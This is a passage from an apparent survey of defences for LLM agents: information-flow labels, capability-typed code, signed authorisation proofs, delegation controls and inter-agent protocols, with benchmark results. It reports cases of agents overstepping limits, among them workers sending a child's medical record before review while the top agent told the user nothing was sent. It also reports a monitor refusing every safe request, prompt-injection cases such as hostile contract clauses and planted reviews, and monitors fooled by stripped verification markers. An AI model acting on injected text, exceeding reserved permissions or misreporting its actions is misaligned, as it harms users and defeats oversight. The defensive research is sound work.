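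Clause A is compatible with the honest contract, because the honest row can serve as ω. It stops some runs without redirecting any. Clause B is incompatible, because ω would have to give at least 0.6 to legal and 0.8 to finance, a total of 1.4, which exceeds 1. The theorem guarantees that no clause can have clause B's effect in an LLMbda program without endorsement.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. That definition would count clause A as interference, because all of its finished runs go to legal. Under the definition they adopted, two compatible distributions differ by at most the average chance of not finishing. For clause A, both the difference and the bound are 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the distributions have nothing in common. If both programs always finish, the distributions must be identical.

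The proof uses a second set of rules that replace a computation with an empty value as soon as its label is one the observer cannot see. Under these rules, the two starting points give the same distribution, ω. Skipping a computation never makes a run less likely to finish, so ω gives each result at least as much probability as either original distribution does. The two original distributions are therefore compatible.

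A hostile clause can therefore still prevent the user from getting her summary. Anyone who can tell that a run stopped may also learn something from the fact that it stopped. An operator's scheduler that automatically reran failed jobs would recreate CaMeL's retry problem outside the part of the system that the theorem covers.

### Endorsement

The summary stays untrusted because it depends on the contract, so a program that needs a trusted page has to endorse it. LLMbda's expression for this is `endorse`. Think of a label as a pair ⟨i, s⟩, where i records integrity and s records secrecy. If `e` has the label ⟨i₂, s₂⟩ and the program asks for the label ⟨i₁, s₁⟩, the result of endorsing `e` has the label

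pc ⊔ ⟨i₁, s₂⟩

where ⊔ combines the marks of two labels. The new integrity comes from the request, but the secrecy always comes from the data. So `endorse [] page` changes {U, S} to {S}. The page is now trusted, but the mail tool still refuses to send it to someone who may not read secrets.

Code that the model writes because of the clause runs with U in its pc. The formula includes the pc, so anything this code endorses keeps the mark U, which prevents hostile text from causing its own endorsement.

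`endorse` is safest when applied to a choice from a short list. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses the chosen category so that it can be the subject of a reply. With four categories, the email's sender controls at most two bits of the reply.

A program that endorses data loses the first theorem's guarantee for integrity, because untrusted text can influence trusted values. The second theorem preserves the guarantee for secrecy. It states that, even for programs that use `endorse`, the same compatibility result holds at every level m whose integrity component is the highest possible. What an observer at such a level can see depends only on the secrecy of values. Endorsement does not change a value's secrecy, so it cannot turn a secret into public data, whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies.

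The theorem also holds with the dimensions swapped, so a program could declassify secrets and the integrity guarantee would still hold. But the theorem provides no guarantee if programs may relabel both dimensions. Sending the summary to the legal department requires no declassification, but sending it to the other party's lawyer would, unless the label already allowed that lawyer to read it.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues published in 2025, also has a noninterference theorem. According to Garby and colleagues, the theorem covers one agent loop, which can use any tools but has a fixed control structure, and treats the model as deterministic. Its secrecy guarantee ignores flows through branches, so a program can send one of two messages depending on a secret. FIDES can also let values such as yes/no answers past a policy because they carry little information, though its evaluation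 did not use this option. Each of these choices is defensible, but a reviewer who looks at a run can't easily tell an intended exception from a leak. In LLMbda, the reviewer can find the intended exceptions by searching the program for `endorse`.

### What the proofs cover

Garby and colleagues wrote the language, its interpreter and the proofs in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model.

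A third theorem connects the interpreter to the language's mathematical definition. It uses a table that lists an answer for every possible conversation at every possible call to the model. With the table fixed, the interpreter is a deterministic function. If the answers in the table are drawn at random using the model's own probabilities, the chance that the interpreter reaches a given result equals the probability that the definition assigns to it. In a real run, a network request supplies each answer, and the proof does not cover the code for that request.

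The theorems hold however badly the model behaves, as long as its answer depends only on the conversation it receives. If a hosted model retained earlier requests, text from the forked conversation could reappear in the main one without its label.

The guarantees also depend on the developer labelling each source correctly and putting a check in each sensitive tool. If `fetch` returned the contract with no label, the interpreter would treat the clause as trusted text, even though every proof would still hold.

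Tools are functions inside the program, which also contains their data. In the benchmark tests, a Python layer copies the bank account into an LLMbda program and copies the result back out. A real mailbox can change while the agent works, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet cover general interaction with outside tools.

### The banking tests

To test whether LLMbda could be used for useful work, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on the banking tasks from AgentDojo. Randori first writes and tests its program on made-up data, with payments that do nothing, so it can read error messages and try again without untrusted text entering the conversation. It then writes a final program for the real account.

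The suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. Across three repetitions on each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5), Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures were on GPT-5.2 and involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the generated program endorsed the text because the task required it. Without `endorse`, the labels block this payment, but they also block legitimate payments.

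These figures are weaker evidence about labels than they seem. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so planning before reading is enough to defeat it. In the other 47, CaMeL resisted the attack in 279 of 282 runs on two models even with its policy checks switched off, so the attacks in this benchmark rarely get far enough to test those checks.

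The results for usefulness, without attacks, are:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Randori without `endorse` | | 30 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | | 18 of 48 |

Garby and colleagues emphasise that Randori completes roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. But Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and in a less strict form, which probably explains part of the difference. The sample is also small, at 16 tasks. On GPT-5.2, the completion rates with 95% confidence intervals are 75% ± 18.9 points for Randori and 37.5% ± 26.6 points for CaMeL with policies.

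### Types that record capabilities

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) move much of the checking to the compiler. In their system, TACIT, an agent acts by submitting short Scala programs, and a program runs only if it compiles. TACIT's types are designed for authorisation, which λ_A, a typed calculus of agent composition, does not address.

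TACIT's capabilities are close to classical ones, but each is an ordinary program value, such as an object that gives access to one directory.

Scala adds to each type a record of the capabilities that a value may use. If `f` is a file, a function that takes a string and writes it to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The part in braces is the capture set. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, is pure, which means that it can use no capabilities. The compiler infers these sets and rejects code that uses a capability its type does not mention, a process called capture checking.

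The example in Odersky and colleagues closely resembles the contract job. An agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The document store returns each contract in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which returns the result wrapped as well. The compiler accepts a function that counts the words in a contract, but rejects one that also writes the text to the file `f`, because that function has `f` in its capture set.

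A pure function written in advance can't summarise a contract, so TACIT also gives the agent access to a trusted local model that reads the wrapped text and returns a wrapped summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text on her terminal, but the agent, which runs on an untrusted hosted model, sees only `Classified(****)`.

The agent reads unclassified text directly, so hostile instructions in that text can influence it. The types only limit what the agent can do once influenced.

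Untrusted code has to compile in a "safe mode" that forbids features such as type casts and reflection, which could hide a capability from the compiler. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues note that a proof for safe mode is still to come. Their guarantees don't cover leaks through timing or termination, and the compiler can't check programs that the agent launches outside Scala.

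### One snippet the compiler accepts and one it rejects

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same checks to individual gaps in a program. A developer or a model writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type T. When execution reaches that point, a model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks the code as if the developer had typed it there. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

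Suppose a function called `withIO` creates a capability `io` for reading files, lends it to a block of code, and returns the block's result. The following two calls are adapted from examples in the paper. The first asks for the text of the style guide:

```
withIO[String] { io =>
  agent("read the style guide using io")
}
// the model writes:  readFile(io, "style.txt")
```

The compiler accepts the model's code. It uses `io` inside the block, where `io` is available, and returns a string, which holds no capabilities.

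The second asks for a function that can read files later:

```
withIO[String => String] { io =>
  agent("return a file reader that uses io")
}
// the model writes:  (path: String) => readFile(io, path)
```

The compiler rejects this code before it runs, reporting that `io` outlives its scope. The function has the type `String ->{io} String`, so returning it would carry `io` out of the block. The capture set of a value outside the block cannot include `io`, which exists only inside it.

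In the first call, the model could also have written `readFile(io, "contract.txt")`, and the compiler would have accepted it. The type allows the code to read files but doesn't restrict which ones. To prevent this, the developer has to lend a narrower capability, such as one for the folder with the style guide. Zhao and colleagues write in their discussion of limits that the type system enforces least authority but does not infer it.

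If the compiler rejects any part of a snippet, none of it runs. In another example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance remains 100. In a language that checks nothing in advance, the subtraction would happen before the error was detected. The compiler cannot foresee every failure, though, so code that compiles can still crash halfway and leave its earlier effects in place.

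### How agents perform under the compiler

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small project with a folder of secrets. They ran 120 trials that combined ordinary tasks with injected instructions, and 11 in which the user herself asked for the secrets. With the secrets wrapped, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any, which mostly confirms that the wrapper works as designed. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. More encouragingly, the models completed at least as many of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper as without it: 99.2% against 83.3% for Claude, and 90.0% against 88.3% for MiniMax.

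Across all four AgentDojo suites, one attack in 1,926 trials succeeded against TACIT. The user had asked for a hotel booking, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent quoted the reviews but booked the right hotel, so the failure lies in how the benchmark counts successful attacks. LACUNA did slightly worse, with 8 successful attacks in 1,898 trials. Zhao and colleagues warn that their types cannot stop an attacker who steers the model into misusing a capability that the task needs.

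Task performance on AgentDojo depends heavily on the suite. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT as comparable to CaMeL, which overstates TACIT's performance in some cases. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workspace tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

It is also unclear how writing typed code affects agents' performance. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, agents that wrote Scala for TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents that made ordinary tool calls. On the same benchmark, however, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The studies used different models, and LACUNA is more demanding for a model because the generated code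 also controls the agent's own loop.

Weaker models struggle most. In the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the snippets that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote. The rejected code did no harm, but the agent made little progress.

### Influence and effects

Labels limit which data can influence a value and who may see it. Capability types limit what a piece of code can do. The contract job shows where the difference matters:

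| Event | LLMbda | TACIT and LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to mail the contract to the outside address | The run stops if the mail tool checks labels | The code does not compile if the contract is wrapped or the code has no mail capability |
| The formatting worker sends harmless mail that its job does not require | The mail goes out if its labels pass the tool's checks | The code does not compile if the worker has no mail capability |
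| The clause changes a figure in the summary | The page is marked untrusted until the program endorses it | The types do not record the influence |

Labels and capabilities overlap. TACIT's wrapper protects secrecy much as a label does, and Garby and colleagues suggest that LLMbda could represent a capability as a trusted value that a tool requires before it acts. They also conjecture that the approaches complement each other, with types rejecting bad code early and labels tracking what happens at run time. Using both would give the developer more to get right, because every source would need a correct label and every task would need a narrow capability.

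Both approaches can handle several agents within one program. In LLMbda, a worker can be a forked and cleared conversation whose answer returns to the orchestrator with its labels. Odersky and colleagues say an outer agent can give a worker a subset of its own capabilities, and the compiler will reject any worker code that exceeds them. They leave a full evaluation with several agents to future work.

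Neither approach covers agents run by different parties. LLMbda's guarantee requires a single interpreter to hold all the labels. If the formatting worker belongs to another firm, the page leaves the interpreter as plain text. The orchestrator could send the label too, but it couldn't check that the other firm honours it. Capability types have the same limit, because the orchestrator's compiler doesn't check the other firm's code. The compiler can control whether the orchestrator may contact the firm and what it may send, but not what the worker then does with the contract.

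## Message delivery, signing authority and tool access as three separate graphs

A tool can require signed proof of approval before it acts, even when the agents involved belong to different firms. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) use a framework to analyse what such a proof can establish.

Zhu and colleagues use the example of a $100 expense claim. The authoritative record, which the agents cannot see, shows that nobody has approved it. A false approval message nevertheless reaches the executor, the agent that can request the payment. Whether the claim is paid depends on who could deliver the message, whose signatures count as approval, and whether the payment tool checks those signatures. Zhu and colleagues represent each of these three factors in a separate graph.

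### The three graphs

The communication graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can deliver messages to the second. An arrow gives no power to approve or pay.

A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of points, not just two. The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action x, the sets of principals whose joint signatures authorise it. We write Qₓ for this list of qualified sets. A group of signers can authorise x if it includes every member of at least one qualified set.

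The execution graph has an arrow from an agent to an action if the agent can request that action. The arrow is guarded if the tool checks a proof before acting, and unguarded otherwise.

Suppose a clerk agent relays the claim. A manager, an accountant and an auditor hold signing keys, and any two of their signatures approve the payment. The clerk can forward a signed approval without being able to sign one, and the executor can request the payment without being able to approve it. One agent may hold several roles, but the graphs record each separately. If the executor's edge to the payment tool doesn't require the signatures, the signing policy has no effect.

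*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) builds a similar separation into a test system. Its coordinating agent writes a proposal that specifies the exact object, destination, operation, principal and policy version, but has no tool to carry it out.

### The proof check and the authority cut

A proof π is a bundle of signed statements. The payment tool accepts it if and only if

Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (some Q in Qₓ satisfies Q ⊆ S(π))

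Bind checks that the signatures cover this claim, action, object, version and scope, so approval of one expense cannot support payment of another. Fresh checks that the proof is within its time limits. S(π) is the set of signers whose signatures the tool has verified, so a manager who signs twice counts once.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in Qₓ

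Under the assumptions below, this is the smallest number of principals an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim.

Policies often give signers unequal roles. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), releasing a payment requested by an AI assistant takes the assistant's signature and that of either an underwriter or the human user. The last row of this table gives the cut for that rule:

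| Policy | Smallest qualified sets | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | {manager} | 1 |
| Any two of manager, accountant and auditor | {manager, accountant}, {manager, auditor}, {accountant, auditor} | 2 |
| Director alone, or manager with accountant | {director}, {manager, accountant} | 1 |
| Assistant with underwriter or human | {assistant, underwriter}, {assistant, human} | 2 |

The third policy has a cut of 1 because the cut depends only on the easiest route. If a person makes the request without an assistant, the rule in *Quantifying Trust* accepts either the person's signature or the underwriter's, so that rule's cut also falls to 1.

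The cut treats all signers as equally hard to compromise. The second and fourth policies both have a cut of 2, but under the fourth, an attacker who controls the underwriter and the human still needs the assistant's signature. This requirement adds less protection if a hostile document can persuade the assistant to sign.

### Assumptions behind the cut

Zhu and colleagues assume that:

1. Each principal controls its own credentials, and nobody can forge or share them.
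2. Honest principals do not sign unsupported false claims.
3. Compromised principals can sign any well-formed false claim.
4. The tool cannot look up the truth for itself.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the cut overstates the protection, whereas a failure of the third or fourth only makes the attack harder. Replayed signatures or a compromised verifier also invalidate the cut. The payment is safe from invalid proofs only if every route to it passes through the check.

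The simplest failure comes from shared credentials. If one administrator can reset both the manager's and the accountant's keys, an attacker who compromises the administrator can satisfy a two-of-three policy alone. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore count "trust domains" instead of signers, grouping components under common administration, key ownership or recovery into one domain. They also account for the power to update, override or replace parts of the system. In their model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route to execution needs five domains, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed and covers only the routes they could identify from the protocol's sources.

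The second assumption is the hardest to defend when the signers are language models, because an attacker who can mislead a signer doesn't need its key. As in the blind-copy example, several models that read the same misleading request might all approve it, which would defeat a two-of-three policy.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) selects AI validators whose failures are not too strongly correlated, with a stricter limit on correlation for riskier actions. This is sensible, but somebody has to estimate the correlations, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool validators at the same time even if they usually fail separately.

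### Authenticated, authorised and true

A statement is authenticated if the verifier can establish who made it. It is authorised, for a given action, if the policy accepts the signers' endorsement as sufficient for that action. It is true if it matches the facts. These properties come apart in the reimbursement example when two signatures are required:

| Message | Authenticated | Authorised | True |
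|---|---|---|---|
| The manager alone signs a false claim of approval | Yes | No | No |
| A relay correctly reports an approval, with no signatures | No | No | Yes |
| Two compromised principals sign a false claim | Yes | Yes | No |

The "says" operator expresses only the first property. A signature check can establish the first two properties, but it cannot detect the third message, however many signatures the policy requires. The freshness test cannot detect it either, because a proof signed a minute ago may describe a record that has since changed.

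The manager and the accountant can make it true that they consent to the payment by signing, but their signatures can't make it true that the employee stayed at the hotel. To check factual claims like this, the tool needs an independent source, such as the hotel's booking record. Zhu and colleagues suggested combining authentication, authorisation and a factual check, but did not test the combination.

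### Fixed messages and rewritten ones

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task came in two versions, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. The executor saw the same text in both, so no model could have told them apart, and the results measure how readily a model acts on a claim.

The first study, which used 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls, varied the route of a message but kept its final wording fixed. Under a criterion set in advance, an effect counted as large if it was at least 10 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. None of the 27 comparisons met this criterion. One smaller effect, a drop of 6.7 points for Nemotron, had an interval that excluded zero, but we would expect about one such interval by chance among 27 comparisons. The result is unsurprising, since the executor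 read the same words each time.

The second study let the relays rewrite the message, using 30 tasks and 20,160 calls. The table compares two of its four routes, A and D, under one signing policy. Each figure is the rate of executed actions on false claims for route D minus the rate for route A, in percentage points:

| Model | Fixed wording | Relays rewrite | Repeat in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
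| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | −33.3 | −40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |

Ten of this study's 27 comparisons met the large-effect standard, but no effect appeared in three models. The routes differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the differences in results to the number of relays. At least 97.5% of valid proofs survived even on route D, so lost proofs cannot explain a 33-point fall. The rewritten wording is the more likely cause.

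Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how one kind of rewriting affects approval. A planning agent proposes an action, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and attaches the note "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". A relay may shorten this to "this action is authorized". On 40 risky actions, the shorter note raised a monitoring model's approval rate from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

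A note marked as unverified can lose that marker through ordinary relaying, without an attacker. Models that wrote summaries dropped the marker in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that compressed notes for a shared memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. After a summariser and a memory compressor had both handled the note, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the marker was intact.

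Preserving the wording about verification status only partly solves the problem. A better summariser preserved it in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries typically stated the authorisation first and added a detached caveat at the end. The marker also made monitors more cautious about everything, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 safe requests when it was present. Most of Hu's models are small and old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. He recommends storing verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system.

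### How models respond to a named source

Telling a model where a claim came from has no consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues gave three models 60 tasks with five different cues about the source. These are the percentages of false claims on which each model chose the protected action:

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned claim | 0.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
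| Authoritative wording | 0.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Verified identity, without authorisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Stale or out-of-scope source | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0.0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Nemotron stopped acting on false claims when shown a verified identity, but it also stopped acting on true ones. We cannot attribute this drop to identity verification, because the metadata meant as a neutral control raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, so most cues had little room to change their behaviour.

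An earlier study of 24 tasks found the opposite effect. When a message came with authenticated delegation, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 points more often on false claims, with similar increases on true claims. The delegation cue combined a verified identity with delegated authority, which may explain the different result.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, isolated the effect of the source label more cleanly. Across 450 tasks, they added a statement to the model's context and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported that action. An untrusted competing statement still lowered the model's score for the correct action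 by about half as much as a trusted one. Labelling a statement as untrusted therefore weakens its influence without removing it, whereas channel separation keeps the statement away from the planning model.

### Requests and payments

Zhu and colleagues also gave each of the four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs, drawn from 48 tasks. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool carried out none of the requests because fixed code rejected every invalid proof. The experiment mainly shows how often the gate has to block requests from some models.

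After each of the 257 refusals, the executor received the true state of the record and chose a safe next step. The result is weak evidence of how models respond to a refusal alone, since the prompt supplied the missing fact.

Models can notice some defects in a proof, such as an old date, but they cannot check a signature that only the tool can verify. In a separate test of ten changes to the proofs, only replaying a stale proof had a large effect in at least three models. It reduced requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama.

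The authority cut does not predict requests either. With no compromised signers, Nemotron proposed the protected action on 40% to 50% of false claims, depending on the policy. Claude proposed it only when enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof, and under the two-of-three policy it did so on 3.3% of false claims. It proposed the action on only 0.8% of true claims under the same policy, so the low rate on false claims does not show good judgement.

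Zhu and colleagues excluded an end-to-end experiment because relay messages broke the required format, which the original check of the executor had missed. As a result, no valid result covers all three graphs together. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the validity checks in the delegation and compromised-signer studies. GPT-5.4 is missing from the five-cue study because its pilot was never completed.

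The most awkward exclusion was in the pilot for a later test of the cut, where Claude and Nemotron formatted their answers correctly but failed checks on their behaviour, leaving only Llama. Llama then acted on none of the false claims below the cut and all of them at the cut. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion could exclude cautious models. The result confirms that the mechanism works with a model selected partly for behaving as expected.

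### Restrictions that fade during delegation

Each handoff between agents must preserve the user's restrictions as well as her request. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 office tasks with no attacker. Each task combines required work with actions that the user reserves for later approval. For example, agents may prepare a batch of supplier payments but may not issue them, even though the tool for issuing them is available.

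On average across five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equal peers in 0.7%, and hierarchies, where supervisors delegate to workers, in 11.7%. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other designs.

In one run, the user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top agent passed on this restriction, but a supervisor below it sent its workers empty messages. Two workers then sent the record to the school, and the top agent told the user that nothing had been sent.

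Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to restatement between the user and the workers. A language model that judged the runs placed 88% of lost restrictions at the first handoff. But lost restrictions cannot explain all the violations. In three-level hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%, so many workers apparently received the restriction and acted anyway. The judge caught 83% of the losses that people had identified in a validation set, so its misses are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

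The designs differed in the number of tool calls and the prompts as well as in structure. DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 7 tool calls per task as a single agent and 90 in a three-level hierarchy, which gave it many more chances to overstep. The single agent's prompt included a reminder to stay within the user's request, while the workers' prompts included an instruction to use all relevant tools.

Combining models can make reserved actions more frequent. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, it carried out reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, even though its handoffs often omitted restrictions. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano filled the other roles, the rate was 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for Nano on its own.

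Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In both, a model reads the user's request and writes one rule for each tool, which specifies the tool's permitted scope and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. In the first defence, Source, a gate checks every call against these original rules. In the second, Chain, another model can narrow the rules at each handoff but fixed code prevents it from widening them, and the gate checks each call against the narrowed version.

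Across all the multi-agent designs with Sol leading Nano, Source reduced the rate of reserved actions from 12.5% to 2.0%, while task completion fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Chain eliminated reserved actions, but completion fell to 57.9% because it blocked more than half of the required calls. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chain still let through reserved actions in 0.2% of tasks.

The tests automatically approved every request for confirmation, which accounts for most of the reserved actions that remained under Source. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, the rate of reserved actions was at most 0.1% for every model. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for Sol and by no more than 1.1 for the others, though agents could not change their plans in the replay.

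In Chain, as in DelegateGuard, no handoff can add authority, but a worker may still receive too little to do its job. The model that narrows the rules is given the subtask and the worker's role but never the user's original request, which probably makes it harder to judge what workers further down the chain will need.

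## SAGA and attenuating tokens: contact and delegation between organisations

In most of the systems described so far, one operator controls the gate that every call passes through. This isn't possible if the formatting worker belongs to another company. The user's firm cannot see the worker's prompts or tools, and its document store has no record of the worker. Each side therefore needs evidence it can check itself.

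SAGA, a security architecture with a working implementation, controls which agents may contact one another. Two draft specifications from 2026 define tokens that carry narrowed authority from one organisation to the next.

### Registering agents and controlling contact

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) places a central service, the Provider, between users. A user registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that she is human. She then registers each of her agents, signing its name, network address and long-term keys, and the Provider adds its own signature. For each one, she also uploads a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which states who may contact the agent and how many of those keys each caller may use.

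The paper gives this example of a policy:

| Who may make contact | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| Alice's calendar agent at the company | 15 |
| Any calendar agent at the company | 10 |
| Any agent at the company | 25 |
| Any of Bob's agents | 100 |

The most specific rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 keys even though a broader rule would give it 25.

These rules rely on names that the other side chooses. The Provider checks that a name is unique, but not that an agent called "calendar_agent" manages a calendar. It also counts keys separately for each calling agent, so an employee who registers five agents covered by the third rule gets 125 keys. Every agent must be registered, which makes it traceable to a person, but the protocol doesn't limit how many agents a person may own. Syros and colleagues nevertheless consider the registration requirement enough to prevent attacks with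 multiple identities.

Suppose agent B wants to contact agent A. The Provider checks A's policy, gives B one of A's one-time keys and reduces B's allowance by one. A and B then derive a shared secret K from that key and B's long-term key, using the Diffie-Hellman method, and A issues a token:

token = Enc_K(N, T_issued, T_expire, Q_max, PAC_B)

N is a random number, the two times set the token's lifetime, Q_max is the number of requests it covers and PAC_B is B's public key. B attaches the token to each request. A checks that the token belongs to B, has not expired and has requests left. The Provider takes no part in the conversation until B needs another key.

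With 15 keys and ten requests per token, Alice's calendar agent can make 150 requests before the owner has to change anything. A compromised agent gets only one key at a time, but it can keep asking for keys until its allowance runs out.

### SAGA's security analysis and overhead

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks on SAGA. Seven fail at a known step of the protocol. For example, an agent that steals a token cannot use it without the key of the agent it was issued to. In the eighth, a malicious agent has a valid token, and the receiving agent accepts its requests until the token expires or reaches its request limit.

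If A's owner notices the abuse, she can block the agent, which stops it from getting new keys. According to the analysis, removing an agent from the contact list also ends its existing token. But the steps listed for A to verify a token do not include checking it against the current policy, so the owner's software would have to delete the token as well.

The analysis assumes an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) points out that the Provider is both the registry and the enforcer of contact policies. A dishonest Provider could therefore give a key to an agent that the policy excludes, and A's listed checks would not reveal it. According to a third-party summary of Syros's 2026 talk on *SAGA*, the team also formally verified the protocol with Verifpal and ProVerif. Such a proof would cover the keys and tokens,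 but not what a language model does with a message it accepts.

For m requests, the protocol adds

c(m) = (RTT + t_crypto) × ⌈m / Q_max⌉

where RTT is the round trip to the Provider and t_crypto, about 7 milliseconds, is the time for the cryptography. A larger quota means fewer trips, but gives a compromised agent longer to act. With the two agents and the Provider on three continents and ten requests per token, the overhead was 0.165 seconds. That is about 0.6% of the 28 seconds that the shortest task took, submitting an expense report. The network delays came from public measurements, not from a live deployment, but the models' own thinking time is so much longer that this hardly matters.

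### Contact does not authorise the request

Suppose the firm's policy allows the agent of the other party's lawyer to contact the firm's assistant to agree a date for signing the contract. The agent asks for the firm's confidential summary instead. All of SAGA's checks pass. Syros and colleagues describe the token as scoped to a task, but none of its five fields records a task or limits what the contacting agent may ask for.

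If the assistant complies, it fetches the summary with the firm's authority and becomes a confused deputy. To prevent this, the firm could issue the lawyer's agent a separate token that covers only the calendar, and the assistant could present that token to the firm's systems when it acts on his requests. The document store would then reject the request for the summary. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, SAGA controls the communication graph and leaves the authorisation and execution graphs to other mechanisms.

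Quotas are also a weak defence against prompt injection. Syros and colleagues claim that limiting the number of interactions protects against attacks like those Triedman and colleagues describe, in which hostile content imitates the system's status reports. A quota can slow the spread of such an attack, but the first hostile message may already compromise the agent that receives it.

Contact policies cover only incoming contact. If the clause in the contract is an instruction to send the text to the drafter's agent, the drafter's policy applies, and he will accept the message. He would have had to register under a verified identity, so the firm could find out who received the contract, but only after it had been sent.

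### What OAuth and the agent protocols settle

OAuth is the usual standard for giving software limited access to an online service. An authorisation server issues a token with a scope, such as permission to read documents, and the service checks the token. When an agent needs to pass on access, it can use OAuth's token exchange (RFC 8693) to ask the server for a new token. That token can record earlier agents in nested "act" claims:

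```
{ "sub": "user",
  "scope": "read_documents send_mail",
  "act": { "sub": "typesetter",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" } } } }
```

The typesetter is the current actor, and the nested claims show how the work reached it. But the token has only one scope and doesn't show what the orchestrator or the coordinator was allowed to do, so the document store cannot check whether the coordinator ever had the right to send mail. Under the standard, recipients must also base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, which leaves the nested claims as a history for auditors.

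The authorisation server can still narrow authority along such a chain by reducing the scope at each exchange. The store has to trust that the server did so, and every handoff needs a call to the server. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposed extension, adds a second claim that the delegator confirms cryptographically, which makes the history verifiable.

Other standards each solve part of the problem:

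| Mechanism | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | How an agent gets a new token from the server | Proof, within the token, that authority narrowed |
| Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension | How to describe permitted actions in detail | How a holder makes a narrower token |
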